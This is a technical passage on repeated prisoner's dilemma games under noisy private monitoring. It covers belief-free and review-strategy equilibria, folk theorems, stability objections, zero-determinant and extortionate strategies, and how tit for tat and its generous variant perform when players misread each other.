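At η = 0.1 these are 0.9375 and 0.0625. With δ = 0.9, *s* is about 0.08, so Y reacts to roughly one bad signal in thirteen. If both players use this strategy and begin by cooperating, each averages 0.9375, and neither can change their own average by playing differently. Each is therefore willing to follow the strategy, even when it calls for punishment. A strategy that fixes the other player's average payoff is called an equalizer. X's payoff depends only on Y's state, so correlation between the errors makes no difference.

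The equilibrium exists if the required *s* is at most 1, which means that δ must be at least 1/(3 − 6η). This minimum is 0.42 at an error rate of 0.1 and 0.83 at 0.3, and at 1/3 no discount factor is high enough. Since Y can start in either state with any probability, the players can reach every pair in which both payoffs lie between V₀ and V₁. As errors vanish, these pairs fill the square with corners (0, 0) and (1, 1), which is three quarters of the area of payoff pairs that both players would accept. Ely and Välimäki show that players can also reach the rest if they are patient enough and their signals are accurate enough.

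More patience alone does not help the two-state strategy. V₁ equals the bound for players who share a public signal and always punish together, and for the same reason stays at 0.9375 as δ approaches 1.

### Waiting for more evidence

Patient players can do better by collecting evidence before they punish. Matsushima (2004), in *Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, proved the folk theorem for the prisoner's dilemma with independent signals, which need not be accurate. The proof uses review strategies, in which a player counts bad signals about the other over many rounds and decides only at the end whether to punish.

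Suppose a review lasts 1,000 rounds, the error rate is 0.1, and the players are so patient that discounting within a review hardly matters. Y expects about 100 bad signals if X always cooperates and 900 if X always defects. Let X fail if Y counts 125 or more, and let failure reduce X's later payoffs by about 500, which is what X would gain by defecting in all 1,000 rounds. If X always cooperates, X fails with probability 0.6%. A single defection raises that probability by only about 0.15 percentage points, but this lowers X's expected later payoffs by 0.74, more than the 0.5 gained. A few dozen defections make failure almost certain. Further defections then add almost no risk, but X's gains make up for the lost 500 only if X defects in every round. X therefore does best by always cooperating or always defecting, and is indifferent between the two, as a belief-free equilibrium requires.

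False alarms now reduce X's total payoff by about 3 every 1,000 rounds, so X's average payoff per round is roughly 0.997 instead of 0.9375. Longer reviews bring it closer to 1, even if the error rate stays the same.

The scheme depends on X not knowing how the review is going. If X knew that Y had already counted 130 bad signals, X would defect for the rest of the review, and if X knew that Y had counted very few, X would defect in some of the remaining periods because there was room for more bad signals. X learns nothing about Y's count from independent signals, but can infer something about it from correlated ones, which undermines the incentive to cooperate throughout the review. *Efficiency in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Imperfect Private Monitoring* allows some correlation, at a fixed error rate, provided that a player's own action reveals more about what the other has seen than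 the player's own signal does. It proves approximate efficiency as δ approaches 1, which is weaker than a full folk theorem.

Outside the prisoner's dilemma, belief-free equilibria generally can't reach every feasible payoff above the players' minmax levels. Hörner and Olszewski (2006) therefore divided the game into blocks of rounds. Each player has a generous and a harsh way of playing a block, and at the start of every block both are optimal whatever has happened before, so beliefs about earlier blocks don't matter. Within a block, players act on beliefs about what the other has seen, but almost perfect signals keep those beliefs nearly correct. This yields a folk theorem for general games with almost perfect private monitoring.

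Sugaya (2022), in *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, combined blocks with reviews and proved a folk theorem for two-player games that needs neither accurate nor independent signals. The main difficulty is getting the players to agree on when a review has gone far enough to change their behaviour. They tell each other through their actions, although each sees the other's actions only with errors. The theorem holds for all but exceptional combinations of signal probabilities, provided each player's signal can take enough different values. In a 2011 draft, which covers any number of players, Sugaya puts the two-player minimum at a player's own number of actions plus twice the other's, or six values in the prisoner's dilemma. A player who sees only "good" or "bad" therefore falls outside the theorem. For such players, the results that apply at a fixed error rate are those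 for independent or sufficiently private signals.

### Are these equilibria stable?

Heller (2017), in *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria*, objects that indifference makes cooperation fragile. Suppose members of a large population meet in pairs to play the repeated game, and more successful strategies spread. Nearly everyone uses the two-state strategy from the example, with δ = 0.9 and η = 0.1, and begins by cooperating. A few newcomers always defect. A newcomer averages 0.9375 against an established player, the same as established players get from one another, because the two-state strategy gives every opponent the same average payoff. But an established player averages −0.31 against a newcomer, while two newcomers get 0 from each other. The newcomers therefore do slightly better overall and spread until everyone defects.

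Heller proves that every belief-free equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma except permanent defection fails a mild test of stability. An equilibrium fails this test only if a chain of successful invasions leads from it to a strategy that no small group can invade. Permanent defection resists every small group of invaders when every signal has some chance of occurring. The belief-based equilibria of Bhaskar and Obara fail for a related reason. Their players are indifferent at the start between grim trigger and constant defection, so constant defectors do no worse than the incumbents against the population and better than the incumbents against other constant defectors. Heller also sketches an extension to review strategies.

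One reply to this objection is that correlated signals can give players strict incentives to follow their strategies. If both players nearly always see the same thing, limited-memory equilibria of the public-signal game remain equilibria, and some of them resist invasion. Letting the players communicate also helps. For independent signals without communication, Heller leaves open whether any cooperative equilibrium is stable. The objection matters more for animals, or for traders who meet strangers and copy what works, than for two firms that have settled into an arrangement, although even those firms lose nothing by drifting away from it.

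An equilibrium that survives one kind of disturbance may not survive another. Heller cites a result by Sugaya and Takahashi that, in general, only belief-free equilibria survive small changes in the monitoring structure. Bhaskar and Obara suspect that these equilibria do not survive if each player's payoffs vary slightly from round to round in ways the other can't see. Their own equilibrium does survive, because a player cooperates in the first round when its payoffs happen to favour cooperation and defects when they don't, so the other player faces the same odds of cooperation as under deliberate mixing.

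Indifference also requires the players to know δ exactly. Cavounidis and colleagues prove that if an equilibrium has to hold at every sufficiently high δ, only permanent defection qualifies in the prisoner's dilemma with independent private signals. In the two-state strategy, for example, the 8% chance of switching makes X indifferent when δ = 0.9. If δ is in fact 0.91, the same probability makes cooperation strictly better for X in every round, even after bad signals. X then never wants to punish, so the threat of punishment is not credible, as in grim trigger.

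### Favourable cases and simpler strategies

Shigenaka and colleagues object that belief-free equilibria sustain cooperation only when δ is close to 1, the error rate is close to 0, or both. This is too harsh for the running example, where δ = 0.42 is enough at an error rate of 0.1. The objection is fairer when cooperation yields little. If cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 2 and raises the other player's by 3, the two-state strategy needs a δ of at least 0.83 at an error rate of 0.1 and at least 0.95 at 0.15. At error rates of 1/6 or more, it fails at every δ.

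Their remedy is to add a third action. It costs a player the same as cooperating but leaves the other worse off by an amount α, like paying full postage to send a friend something unpleasant. It has its own signal, and each player mistakes any action for each of the other two with probability ε. A player who sees "defect" uses the harmful action once in the next round, then goes back to cooperating unless another "defect" signal arrives. Since the harmful action costs no more than cooperation, the punisher doesn't mind using it. The strategy is an equilibrium if

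α ≥ (T − R)/[δ(1 − 3ε)].

A defection gains T − R and raises the chance of being punished in the next round from ε to 1 − 2ε. With T − R = 0.5, ε = 0.1 and a discount factor δ of 0.9, the loss α from being punished must be at least 0.79 to deter defection, and at that minimum the players average 0.93 each. They get the same average at δ = 0.3, where even perfect monitoring could not sustain cooperation in the original game, if α can be as large as 2.4. Shigenaka and colleagues prove that no belief-free equilibrium of the enlarged game does better for two players. But the method changes the game, and it doesn't help players who lack a well-calibrated way to hurt each other with little harm to themselves.

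Joe, Iwasaki and colleagues (2012), in *Automated Equilibrium Analysis of Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, kept the original two actions and searched for simple strategies by computer. They described each strategy as a machine that moves between states according to the signals it receives, and checked all 5,832 machines with at most three states. With nearly perfect private signals, only eleven could be equilibria over a reasonably wide range of signal probabilities, and only one of those was more efficient than grim trigger. That strategy cooperates until it receives a bad signal, defects until it has received two bad signals in a row, then cooperates again.

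Returning to cooperation after *bad* signals lets the players resume cooperating at the same time, because two bad signals in a row suggest that the other player is punishing too and is about to return. A version that returns after one bad signal recovers from errors faster, but it cooperates in every second round against a permanent defector, which makes defecting too attractive. These strategies can be equilibria without randomising because Joe and colleagues let the errors be correlated, so a player's signal gives some information about what the other saw.

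### What talking adds

If the players can announce their signals after each round, they have public information again and can agree on when to punish, but they need a reason to be truthful. When each player has a separate public signal, the players avoid waste by compensating Y whenever X is punished. With private signals, Y would be the one reporting on X, and would profit from false accusations. The usual solution is to make a player's reports affect only the other player's future payoffs, so that a player gains nothing by lying. Heller finds that such equilibria pass a standard test of evolutionary stability, because the players can have strict reasons to act as agreed and be indifferent only about what they report.

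*The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring and Public Communication* (Sugaya, 2012) shows that patient players who can talk can reach any feasible payoff pair that gives both more than mutual defection, provided two conditions hold. Every signal must have some chance of occurring, and the other player's two actions must produce different signal probabilities. A good-or-bad signal with any error rate between zero and one half meets both conditions, whether or not the errors are correlated.

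Some economists object that allowing communication changes the problem, since private monitoring was meant to describe players who lack public information. Firms that want to fix prices may also be forbidden to talk. Heller concludes that if stable cooperation proves impossible with independent signals and no communication, competition law could do much to prevent collusion by stopping rivals from talking.

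### Vanishing error, unlimited patience and a fixed error rate

The folk theorems for private signals differ in what they send to a limit. Some fix a target payoff and then require errors to be rare enough. Others accept any fixed error rate and require players to be patient enough. For the prisoner's dilemma without communication, except in the last row, the position is as follows:

| Method | Signals | Error rate | Patience | Payoffs reached |
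|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing grim trigger with defection (Bhaskar and Obara) | Independent or correlated | Must approach 0 | δ above 1/3 in the example, with a public lottery | (1, 1), and all others under a further condition |
| Indifference in every round (Ely and Välimäki) | Independent or correlated | Must approach 0 | δ near 1 | All pairs above mutual defection |
| Long reviews (Matsushima) | Independent | Fixed | δ near 1 | All pairs above mutual defection |
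| Reviews with messages through actions (Sugaya) | Almost any, with at least six values | Fixed | δ near 1 | All pairs above mutual defection |
| Public announcements (Sugaya) | Good or bad is enough | Fixed, below 1/2 | δ near 1 | All pairs above mutual defection |

Unlimited patience can make up for a fixed error rate, at least when signals are independent or rich enough. Accurate signals compensate less well for impatience, because full cooperation in the example can't be sustained if δ is below 1/3, however low the error rate.

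Real players have a fixed error rate and a fixed δ, and for them the theory gives only a range for the best equilibrium payoff. At η = 0.1 and δ = 0.9, each player can average 0.9375 with the two-state strategy, and Sugaya and Wolitzky's bound allows at most 0.998. The review strategies that would come closer to the upper bound need hundreds of rounds of evidence, and at δ = 0.9 a payoff a hundred rounds away is worth less than 1/30,000 of the same payoff today.

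## Strategies that force a linear relation between payoffs

The folk theorems assume that both players want high payoffs. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) shows that, without this assumption, one player, X, can choose four probabilities that force a linear relation between the two players' long-run average payoffs, whatever the other player, Y, does. For example, X can fix Y's average at a chosen value, or ensure that X's payoff exceeds P by three times as much as Y's does. When players misread each other, X can still force such relations, but fewer of them.

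Press and Dyson wrote each player's average payoff as a ratio of two determinants, which are numbers computed from a square table of probabilities and payoffs. One column of the table depends only on X's strategy, and X can choose it so that a determinant becomes zero, which is why these are called "zero-determinant strategies". Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund (2015), in *Partners or rivals?*, point out that in 1997 Boerlijst and colleagues had already derived strategies that fix the other player's payoff. They also give a shorter proof without determinants, based on an approach that Akin (2012) had generalised in *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. This proof also works when players misread signals.

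### The averaging argument

Suppose X follows a memory-one strategy. X cooperates with probability p₁ after cooperating and seeing a good signal, p₂ after cooperating and seeing a bad one, p₃ after defecting and seeing a good one, and p₄ after defecting and seeing a bad one.

Over N rounds, the changes in X's probability of cooperating from one round to the next add up to the last probability minus the first, because the terms in between cancel. This sum lies between −1 and 1, so the average change is at most 1/N in size and tends to zero over a long game.

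The difference also depends on what the players did in the round:

| Actions in the round | Change in X's probability of cooperating |
|---|---|
| Both cooperate | (1 − η)p₁ + ηp₂ − 1 |
| Only X cooperates | ηp₁ + (1 − η)p₂ − 1 |
| Only Y cooperates | (1 − η)p₃ + ηp₄ |
| Both defect | ηp₃ + (1 − η)p₄ |

In the top row, X has just cooperated, so the present probability counts as 1. X sees a good signal with probability 1 − η and then cooperates with probability p₁. Otherwise, X sees a bad signal and cooperates with probability p₂. The other rows work in the same way. Y's strategy determines only how often each row occurs. Weighted by these frequencies, the four changes average zero even if Y remembers a thousand rounds or makes errors that coincide with X's.

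X can now choose the probabilities so that the change in each row equals αx + βy + γ, where x and y are the expected payoffs of X and Y in that row and α, β and γ are constants:

(1 − η)p₁ + ηp₂ − 1 = αR_E + βR_E + γ

ηp₁ + (1 − η)p₂ − 1 = αS_E + βT_E + γ

(1 − η)p₃ + ηp₄ = αT_E + βS_E + γ

ηp₃ + (1 − η)p₄ = αP_E + βP_E + γ

The left-hand sides average zero, so the right-hand sides do too. The players' average payoffs therefore satisfy αx + βy + γ = 0, a straight line in the payoff plane. Hao and colleagues were the first to derive these four equations, using determinants.

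If α is 0 and β is negative, for instance, X becomes less likely to cooperate after rounds in which Y gets more than a certain payoff, and more likely after rounds in which Y gets less. X's probability of cooperating can't keep rising or falling forever, so Y's long-run average payoff must equal that value.

The argument also limits how far the payoffs can stray from the line in a finite game, because the expected value of αx + βy + γ, summed over any number of rounds, stays between −1 and 1. *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting* (2026) also finds that these strategies control payoffs more strongly than the linear relation implies, and expresses the extra control as an inequality.

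With discounting, the same reasoning applies to δ times X's probability of cooperating in the next round minus its probability of cooperating in the present round. The discounted average of these differences is −(1 − δ)p₀, where p₀ is the probability that X cooperates in the first round. The equations then contain δ and p₀, but the relation between the payoffs is still exactly linear.

### Which lines X can force

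X can't force every line, because p₁ to p₄ must lie between 0 and 1. Without errors or discounting, this means that X's probability of cooperating can only fall or stay the same after X cooperates, and can only rise or stay the same after X defects. The line must therefore separate the two corners of the payoff region where X cooperates from the two where X defects, although it may touch a corner on either side.

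A horizontal line, which fixes Y's payoff, can separate the outcomes where X cooperates from those where X defects at any height from P to R. A vertical line, which would fix X's own payoff, can't. In the example, X gets 1 or −0.5 when cooperating and 1.5 or 0 when defecting, and no single value separates these pairs. Press and Dyson concluded that X can set Y's score but not X's own.

Errors also limit the ratio between changes in X's probability of cooperating. After both players cooperate, this probability falls by (1 − η)(1 − p₁) + η(1 − p₂). After X alone cooperates, it falls by η(1 − p₁) + (1 − η)(1 − p₂). Both expressions are weighted averages of the non-negative numbers 1 − p₁ and 1 − p₂, so neither can be more than (1 − η)/η times the other. The same limit applies to the two increases in this probability after X defects.

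Each fall or rise is proportional to the distance between its corner and the line. At an error rate of 0.1, X can therefore force a line only if, of the two corners where X cooperates, the farther is at most nine times as far from the line as the nearer. The same condition applies to the two corners where X defects. The limit drops to 4 at an error rate of 0.2 and about 2.3 at 0.3, because X can't treat two of Y's actions very differently if X often confuses them.

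### Fixing the other player's payoff

To fix Y's payoff at κ in the example, X needs the horizontal line y = κ. With expected payoffs fixed at 1.5, 1, 0 and −0.5, the corners where X cooperates are at heights 1 and 1.5, and those where X defects are at 0 and −0.5. At η = 0.1, the restriction is

1.5 − κ ≤ 9(1 − κ) and κ + 0.5 ≤ 9κ,

so κ must lie between 0.0625 and 0.9375. Mamiya and colleagues derive the interval for general payoffs. It runs from

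P_E + η(P_E − S_E)/(1 − 2η) to R_E − η(T_E − R_E)/(1 − 2η).

A simple strategy reaches every value in this interval. X cooperates with a higher probability after a good signal than after a bad one, regardless of X's own last move. By cooperating, Y loses 0.5 but raises the probability of a good signal by 1 − 2η, and each unit increase in X's probability of cooperating is worth 1.5 to Y. Y breaks even if the gap between X's two probabilities is 1/(3 − 6η), which is 1/3 without errors and 5/12 at η = 0.1.

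X can then raise or lower the two probabilities together. If X cooperates with probability 5/12 after a good signal and never after a bad one, Y's average payoff is 0.0625. If X always cooperates after a good signal and cooperates with probability 7/12 after a bad one, Y's average payoff is 0.9375.

X must know the error rate to choose the right gap between the probabilities of cooperating after good and bad signals. Mamiya and Ichinose give an error-free example in which X cooperates with probability 2/3 after a good signal and 1/3 after a bad one, which fixes Y's payoff at 0.5. If X uses these probabilities when one signal in ten is wrong, Y averages 0.45 by always cooperating and 0.55 by always defecting, so X rewards defection while believing that Y's choices don't affect Y's payoff.

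The gap can't exceed 1, so X can no longer fix Y's payoff when η is above 1/3. At exactly 1/3, X has to respond as sharply as possible and can fix Y's payoff only at 0.5. With discounting, X's response comes one round later and is worth δ times as much, so the condition becomes δ(1 − 2η) ≥ 1/3. Equalizers therefore need the same minimum discount factors as the two-state strategy that sustained cooperation with private signals. When δ is at its minimum in the example, tit for tat is the only equalizer.

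If realised payoffs stay fixed instead, errors multiply the benefit of cooperation by 1 − 2η, and X can return only a fraction 1 − 2η of that reduced benefit in response to a good signal. X can therefore fix Y's payoff only if 1.5(1 − 2η)² is at least 0.5, which requires an error rate of at most about 0.211.

| η | Interval, expected payoffs fixed | Minimum δ | Interval, realised payoffs fixed | Minimum δ |
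|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1 | 0.33 | 0 to 1 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.0625 to 0.9375 | 0.42 | 0.2125 to 0.7875 | 0.52 |
| 0.2 | 0.1667 to 0.8333 | 0.56 | 0.4667 to 0.5333 | 0.93 |
| 0.3 | 0.375 to 0.625 | 0.83 | none | none |

The intervals don't depend on δ as long as δ is above the minimum. An impatient X can still reach every value in the interval by also choosing the right probability of cooperating in the first round.

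Any two equalizers are in equilibrium with each other, as are two players who both use the two-state strategy. The payoff pairs that equalizers produce fill a square whose sides are the interval in the table. When equalizers fix expected payoffs, the square's area is 1 without errors, 0.77 at η = 0.1, 0.44 at 0.2 and 0.06 at 0.3. When they fix realised payoffs, it is 0.33 at η = 0.1 and 0.004 at 0.2.

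Press and Dyson suggested that two players who both know about these strategies could agree to set each other's score to R. Neither would gain by defecting, and each could punish the other for it. With errors, the highest scores they can agree on are at the top corner of the square, which is (0.9375, 0.9375) or (0.7875, 0.7875) at η = 0.1.

Hao and colleagues analyse misreading and note that the approach extends easily to execution errors. In the example, if X sees what both players actually did but each player's intended move flips with probability *e*, X's actual probability of cooperating lies between *e* and 1 − *e*. The gap needed to fix Y's payoff is 1/3, as without errors, because X sees Y's move correctly. X can therefore set Y's average anywhere from 1.5*e* to 1 − 1.5*e*, or from 0.15 to 0.85 at *e* = 0.1. This interval shrinks to a single point at an error rate of 1/3, compared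 with 0.211 for misreading when realised payoffs are fixed.

### Taking a fixed multiple of the other player's gains

Press and Dyson's most striking strategies are extortionate. X forces a line that passes through the point of mutual defection and along which

x − P = χ(y − P),

where χ, the extortion factor, is greater than 1. X then never earns less than Y, and Y can earn more only by letting X earn more still. Y's best response is to cooperate in every round. With Axelrod's payoffs and a factor of 3, X averages 3.73 and Y 1.91 if Y does so, although both would get 3 from mutual cooperation. Press and Dyson simulated an opponent who repeatedly made small changes that raised its own payoff. In all ten runs they plotted, with a factor of 5, X ended up with the highest payoff the strategy allowed, 3.94, while the opponent got 1.59.

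In the running example without errors, X can force its average payoff to be three times Y's by cooperating with probability 0.6 after Y cooperates and never after Y defects. If Y always cooperates, X averages 1.2 and Y averages 0.4. If Y always defects, both average 0.

Hao and colleagues prove that this kind of extortion, which they call strong extortion, is impossible at any positive error rate. To force a line through (P_E, P_E), X must never cooperate after mutual defection. But X sometimes sees a good signal after mutual defection, so X must also never cooperate after defecting and seeing a good signal. Once X defected, X would then never return to cooperation, even if Y cooperated. X's probability of cooperating would therefore change by zero both after mutual defection and after a round in which only Y cooperated. These changes must be proportional to the distances of the corresponding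 payoff corners from the line, which is impossible because the first corner lies on the line and the second does not.

X can still ensure that X's payoff changes by χ times as much as Y's, but only around a baseline κ that is higher than P_E, so the line becomes x − κ = χ(y − κ). Hao and colleagues call this weak extortion. At η = 0.1 and χ = 3, κ must be at least 0.1875 in the example. X can reach that minimum by cooperating with probability 0.75 after a good signal and never after a bad one. If Y always cooperates, Y averages about 0.51 and X 1.16. If Y always defects, X cooperates by mistake in 7.5% of rounds, so Y averages 0.11 and X −0.04, which is less than X could have earned by always defecting.

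X can still defect in every round to guarantee that it never earns less than Y. But this removes the incentive to cooperate that extortion was meant to give Y.

### The minimum multiple

Errors also rule out small multiples. At factor χ and baseline κ in the example, the distances from the line to the corners where X cooperates are in the proportion

(χ − 1)(1 − κ) to (χ − 1)(1.5 − κ) + 2,

and those for the corners where X defects are in the proportion

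(χ − 1)κ to (χ − 1)(κ + 0.5) + 2.

In each pair, the larger number can be at most (1 − η)/η times the smaller one. Adding the two conditions eliminates κ and leaves

χ ≥ 1 + 4η/(1 − 3η).

The minimum is 1.57 at an error rate of 0.1, 3 at 0.2 and 13 at 0.3, and X can reach it only with κ = 0.5. For larger multiples there is a range of baselines around 0.5. Mamiya and colleagues also work out the minimum for players who discount the future:

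| η | δ = 1 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.24 | 1.57 |
| 0.1 | 1.57 | 1.97 | 2.57 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 3.97 | 5.73 |
| 0.3 | 13 | 33 | none |

The minimum in the example depends on δ and η only through the product δ(1 − 2η), so a δ of 0.8 with perfect signals gives the same minimum as an error rate of 0.1 without discounting. Impatience and misreading both weaken the link between what Y does now and what X does in return.

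A large multiple leaves Y with little reason to cooperate. If X forces a factor of 13 at η = 0.3, Y averages 0.55 by always cooperating and 0.45 by always defecting, while X averages 1.15 and −0.15 respectively. Y can therefore reduce X's payoff by 1.3 per round while giving up only 0.1. Press and Dyson compared extortion of an opponent who understands it to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. Errors reduce the payoff Y gives up by refusing.

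With realised payoffs fixed, the minimum multiple that X can force rises faster, to 1.74 at η = 0.1 and 15 at η = 0.2. Mamiya and Ichinose illustrate weak extortion at η = 0.2 with this minimum multiple.

Tit for tat forces the smallest multiple in the example. Without errors or discounting, it is the fair strategy in this family and guarantees both players the same average payoff, so χ is 1. With an error rate of 0.1 and expected payoffs held fixed, it forces x − 0.5 = 1.57(y − 0.5), so its user does better than a cooperative opponent and worse than one who mostly defects.

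### Why generous strategies lose their baseline

Extortioners do badly against each other, because if X's gain is three times Y's and Y's is three times X's, both gains must be zero. Stewart and Plotkin introduced generous strategies, which instead enforce a line through the mutual cooperation payoffs, x − R = χ(y − R), so whenever Y falls short of R, X falls short by χ times as much. In an experiment by Hilbe and colleagues, people played against computer programs. The extortionate programs outscored the people in every game, but the generous programs earned more on average than the extortionate ones, because people became more cooperative over time only if the program was generous.

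Without errors, two generous players each get R, and neither can gain by deviating if they are patient enough. In the example, X can force a factor of 3 by always cooperating after a good signal and with probability 0.4 after a bad one.

Errors push this baseline below R_E for the same reason that they push the extortioner's above P_E. To force a line through (R_E, R_E), X must not become less likely to cooperate after mutual cooperation. But X sometimes sees a bad signal even when both players cooperated, so X would have to ignore bad signals after cooperating and could no longer respond to Y's defections. Mamiya and colleagues therefore find that neither extortionate nor generous strategies exist at any positive error rate. Every possible baseline lies strictly between P_E and R_E.

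At η = 0.1 and a factor of 3, the highest baseline in the example is 0.8125. X reaches it by always cooperating after a good signal and cooperating with probability 0.25 after a bad one. Two players who both do this average 0.8125 each, below the 0.9375 that two equalizers can give each other.

With errors, generous strategies also stop being an equilibrium. If Y switches to unconditional cooperation, X sees fewer bad signals, and Y's average payoff rises from the baseline of 0.8125, which the strategy earns against itself, to about 0.89. Y gains because the line relating the two payoffs slopes upward, so Y always does best by cooperating as much as possible. Without errors, a generous pair already cooperates in every round, so Y cannot gain by cooperating more. With errors, Y earns more by forgiving every bad signal than by punishing any of them, but X could then exploit Y by defecting.

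### No other memory-one strategies force a line

X can force a linear relation between the payoffs by satisfying the four equations. Mamiya and Ichinose prove that, with or without observation errors, the only other memory-one strategies that can do this are unconditional ones, in which X cooperates with the same probability in every round whatever happened before.

The proof uses Press and Dyson's determinant. A determinant is zero exactly when its columns are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them, with weights that are not all zero, is zero in every row. The dependence must hold for every strategy Y might use, so all terms containing Y's probabilities must cancel. This happens only if the columns containing those probabilities have zero weight, which leaves the four equations, or if p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄ are all equal.

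An unconditional strategy forces a linear relation for a simpler reason. If X cooperates with a fixed probability *r*, both players' expected payoffs in a round depend only on whether Y cooperates. Their average payoffs therefore lie on the segment between the point where Y always cooperates and the point where Y always defects. In the example with expected payoffs fixed, this segment lies on x + 3y = 4*r*, parallel to the edges on which X always cooperates or always defects. X's misreadings don't affect the line because X ignores the signals. But the line slopes downward, so any move along it that raises Y's payoff lowers X's.

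Mamiya and Ichinose checked the theorem numerically by playing fixed strategies against 1,000 random memory-one opponents and two unconditional ones, at error rates of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The payoff pairs lay on a line for the equalizers, the extortioners and the unconditional strategies. The pairs for win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats its last move after a high payoff and changes it after a low one, were scattered over an area.

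In their plots, tit for tat also forces a line at every error rate, but only because of the payoffs used. With errors, it satisfies the four equations only if T + S = R + P, as in the running example. With Axelrod's payoffs, it forces no line even if only one observation in a thousand is misread, although the average payoffs then stay close to a line.

The theorem covers strategies that depend only on the last round. Outside the prisoner's dilemma, *Necessary and Sufficient Condition for the Existence of Zero-Determinant Strategies* (2022) establishes which repeated games allow a player to force a linear relation between payoffs when signals are perfect and players don't discount future payoffs. It leaves the condition for discounting and imperfect monitoring to future work, and suggests that the condition will depend heavily on which signals each player can receive.

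### Forcing an inequality instead of a line

Observation errors narrow the range of linear payoff relations a player can enforce, but the remaining relations still hold exactly. Other disturbances rule out such relations altogether. Liu, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Positive and Negative Determinant Strategies in Repeated Games with Behavior-Value Inconsistency*, add an internal cost for players whose actions differ from what they think, and prove that no zero-determinant strategy exists when this cost is present.

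X can still keep a weighted combination of the two average payoffs above or below zero. For example, X can hold Y's payoff below a chosen value or ensure that X earns more than Y. For many purposes this is as useful as enforcing an exact linear relation. A firm that wants to deter a rival from cutting prices only needs to keep the rival's profit from exceeding a certain level.

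## How familiar reciprocal strategies fare when errors occur

Players who use tit for tat or win-stay, lose-shift reward and punish each other without trying to fix each other's payoffs. The question is how close two players using the same strategy come to (1, 1), the best symmetric point in the region. With expected payoffs fixed at 1.5, 1, 0 and −0.5, that point doesn't move as errors increase, so any shortfall comes from how the players respond to errors. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 0.5 and raises the other's by 1.5, so two players who each cooperate in a share *z* of rounds both average *z*. Players misread each other independently at rate η and don't discount the future, except in cases with execution errors or a discount factor.

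### Tit for tat

A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move, as far as the signal reveals it. Suppose X and Y both do this, and X misreads Y's cooperation in round 1. With C for cooperation and D for defection, play continues like this:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | C | D | C | D | C | D |
| **Y** | C | C | D | C | D | C |

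Suppose two tit-for-tat players, X and Y, are cooperating, and X misreads Y's cooperation in round 1 as defection. X defects in round 2, Y retaliates in round 3, and they keep taking turns defecting until one of them misreads a move again. If Y misreads X's round 2 defection as cooperation, both cooperate in round 3. If X instead misreads Y's round 2 cooperation as defection, both defect in round 3. These two errors are equally likely, and mutual defection lasts as long on average as mutual cooperation before the next error ends it.

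Two tit-for-tat players average 1 without errors, but only 0.5 at any positive rate of observation error, however small. If each cooperates with probability *z* in one round and misreads the other's move with probability η, each cooperates in the next round with probability (1 − η)*z* + η(1 − *z*). This probability stays constant only at *z* = 1/2, so they cooperate half the time in the long run. For general payoffs, *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2007) gives the average as (T + R + P + S)/4, which also holds for execution errors. *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* (Murase and Baek, 2020) notes that two players who toss coins do just as well.

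Cooperation declines more slowly at lower error rates. In round *t* each player cooperates with probability 1/2 + (1 − 2η)^(*t* − 1)/2, so at an error rate of 1% cooperation takes about 35 rounds to fall to 75%. Because the decline is gradual, players who discount the future more heavily lose less. At a 1% error rate, the average payoff is 0.92 if δ = 0.9 and 0.67 if δ = 0.99. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, found that the performance of tit for tat deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low noise. This holds for long relationships between patient players.

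Patient players also have a reason to abandon tit-for-tat. At η = 0.05, a player who always cooperates against it averages 0.925, compared with 0.5 for one who retaliates.

Tit for tat owes its reputation to Axelrod's tournaments, in which the programs made no observation or execution errors. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, recovered the original code of the 63 entries and reran the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won about 63% of the runs, and Otto Borufsen's entry, a variant that can break out of alternating retaliation, won 31%. The researchers also report that several lesser-known entries do well under noise. Tit for tat did rather poorly in the noisy computer tournament described in *When in Doubt*.

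### Generous tit for tat

Molander's remedy was to add some unconditional generosity. In generous tit for tat, which Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund studied in 1992, a player always cooperates after a good signal and cooperates with probability *q* after a bad one.

If both players cooperate with probability *z*, each sees a good signal with probability η + (1 − 2η)*z*. In the long run, *z* must therefore equal *q* + (1 − *q*)[η + (1 − 2η)*z*], which gives

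*z* = [η + (1 − η)*q*] / [1 − (1 − 2η)(1 − *q*)].

With *q* = 0, players cooperate half the time, as before. When η = 0.05 and they forgive one bad signal in ten (*q* = 0.1), they cooperate 76% of the time.

Too much forgiveness invites defection. A player gains nothing by defecting if the other's chance of cooperating is at least 1/(3 − 6η) lower after a bad signal than after a good one, which is the gap that an equalizer uses. The largest safe value is therefore

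*q* = 1 − 1/[3(1 − 2η)].

At η = 0.05, players forgive a defection with probability of about 0.63 and cooperate 97.2% of the time. Their payoff of 0.972 is the highest that an equalizer strategy can fix, and it equals the bound for players who share a public signal and always punish together. Less patient players must forgive less because the punishment comes a round later, but they still average 0.972 if they start by cooperating.

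| η | Largest safe *q* | Generous tit for tat | Win-stay, lose-shift | Tit for tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.66 | 0.995 | 0.971 | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.972 | 0.865 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.938 | 0.756 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.833 | 0.608 | 0.5 |

The largest safe probability of forgiving a defection, *q*, falls as observation errors become more frequent. It reaches zero at η = 1/3, where generous tit for tat becomes ordinary tit for tat.

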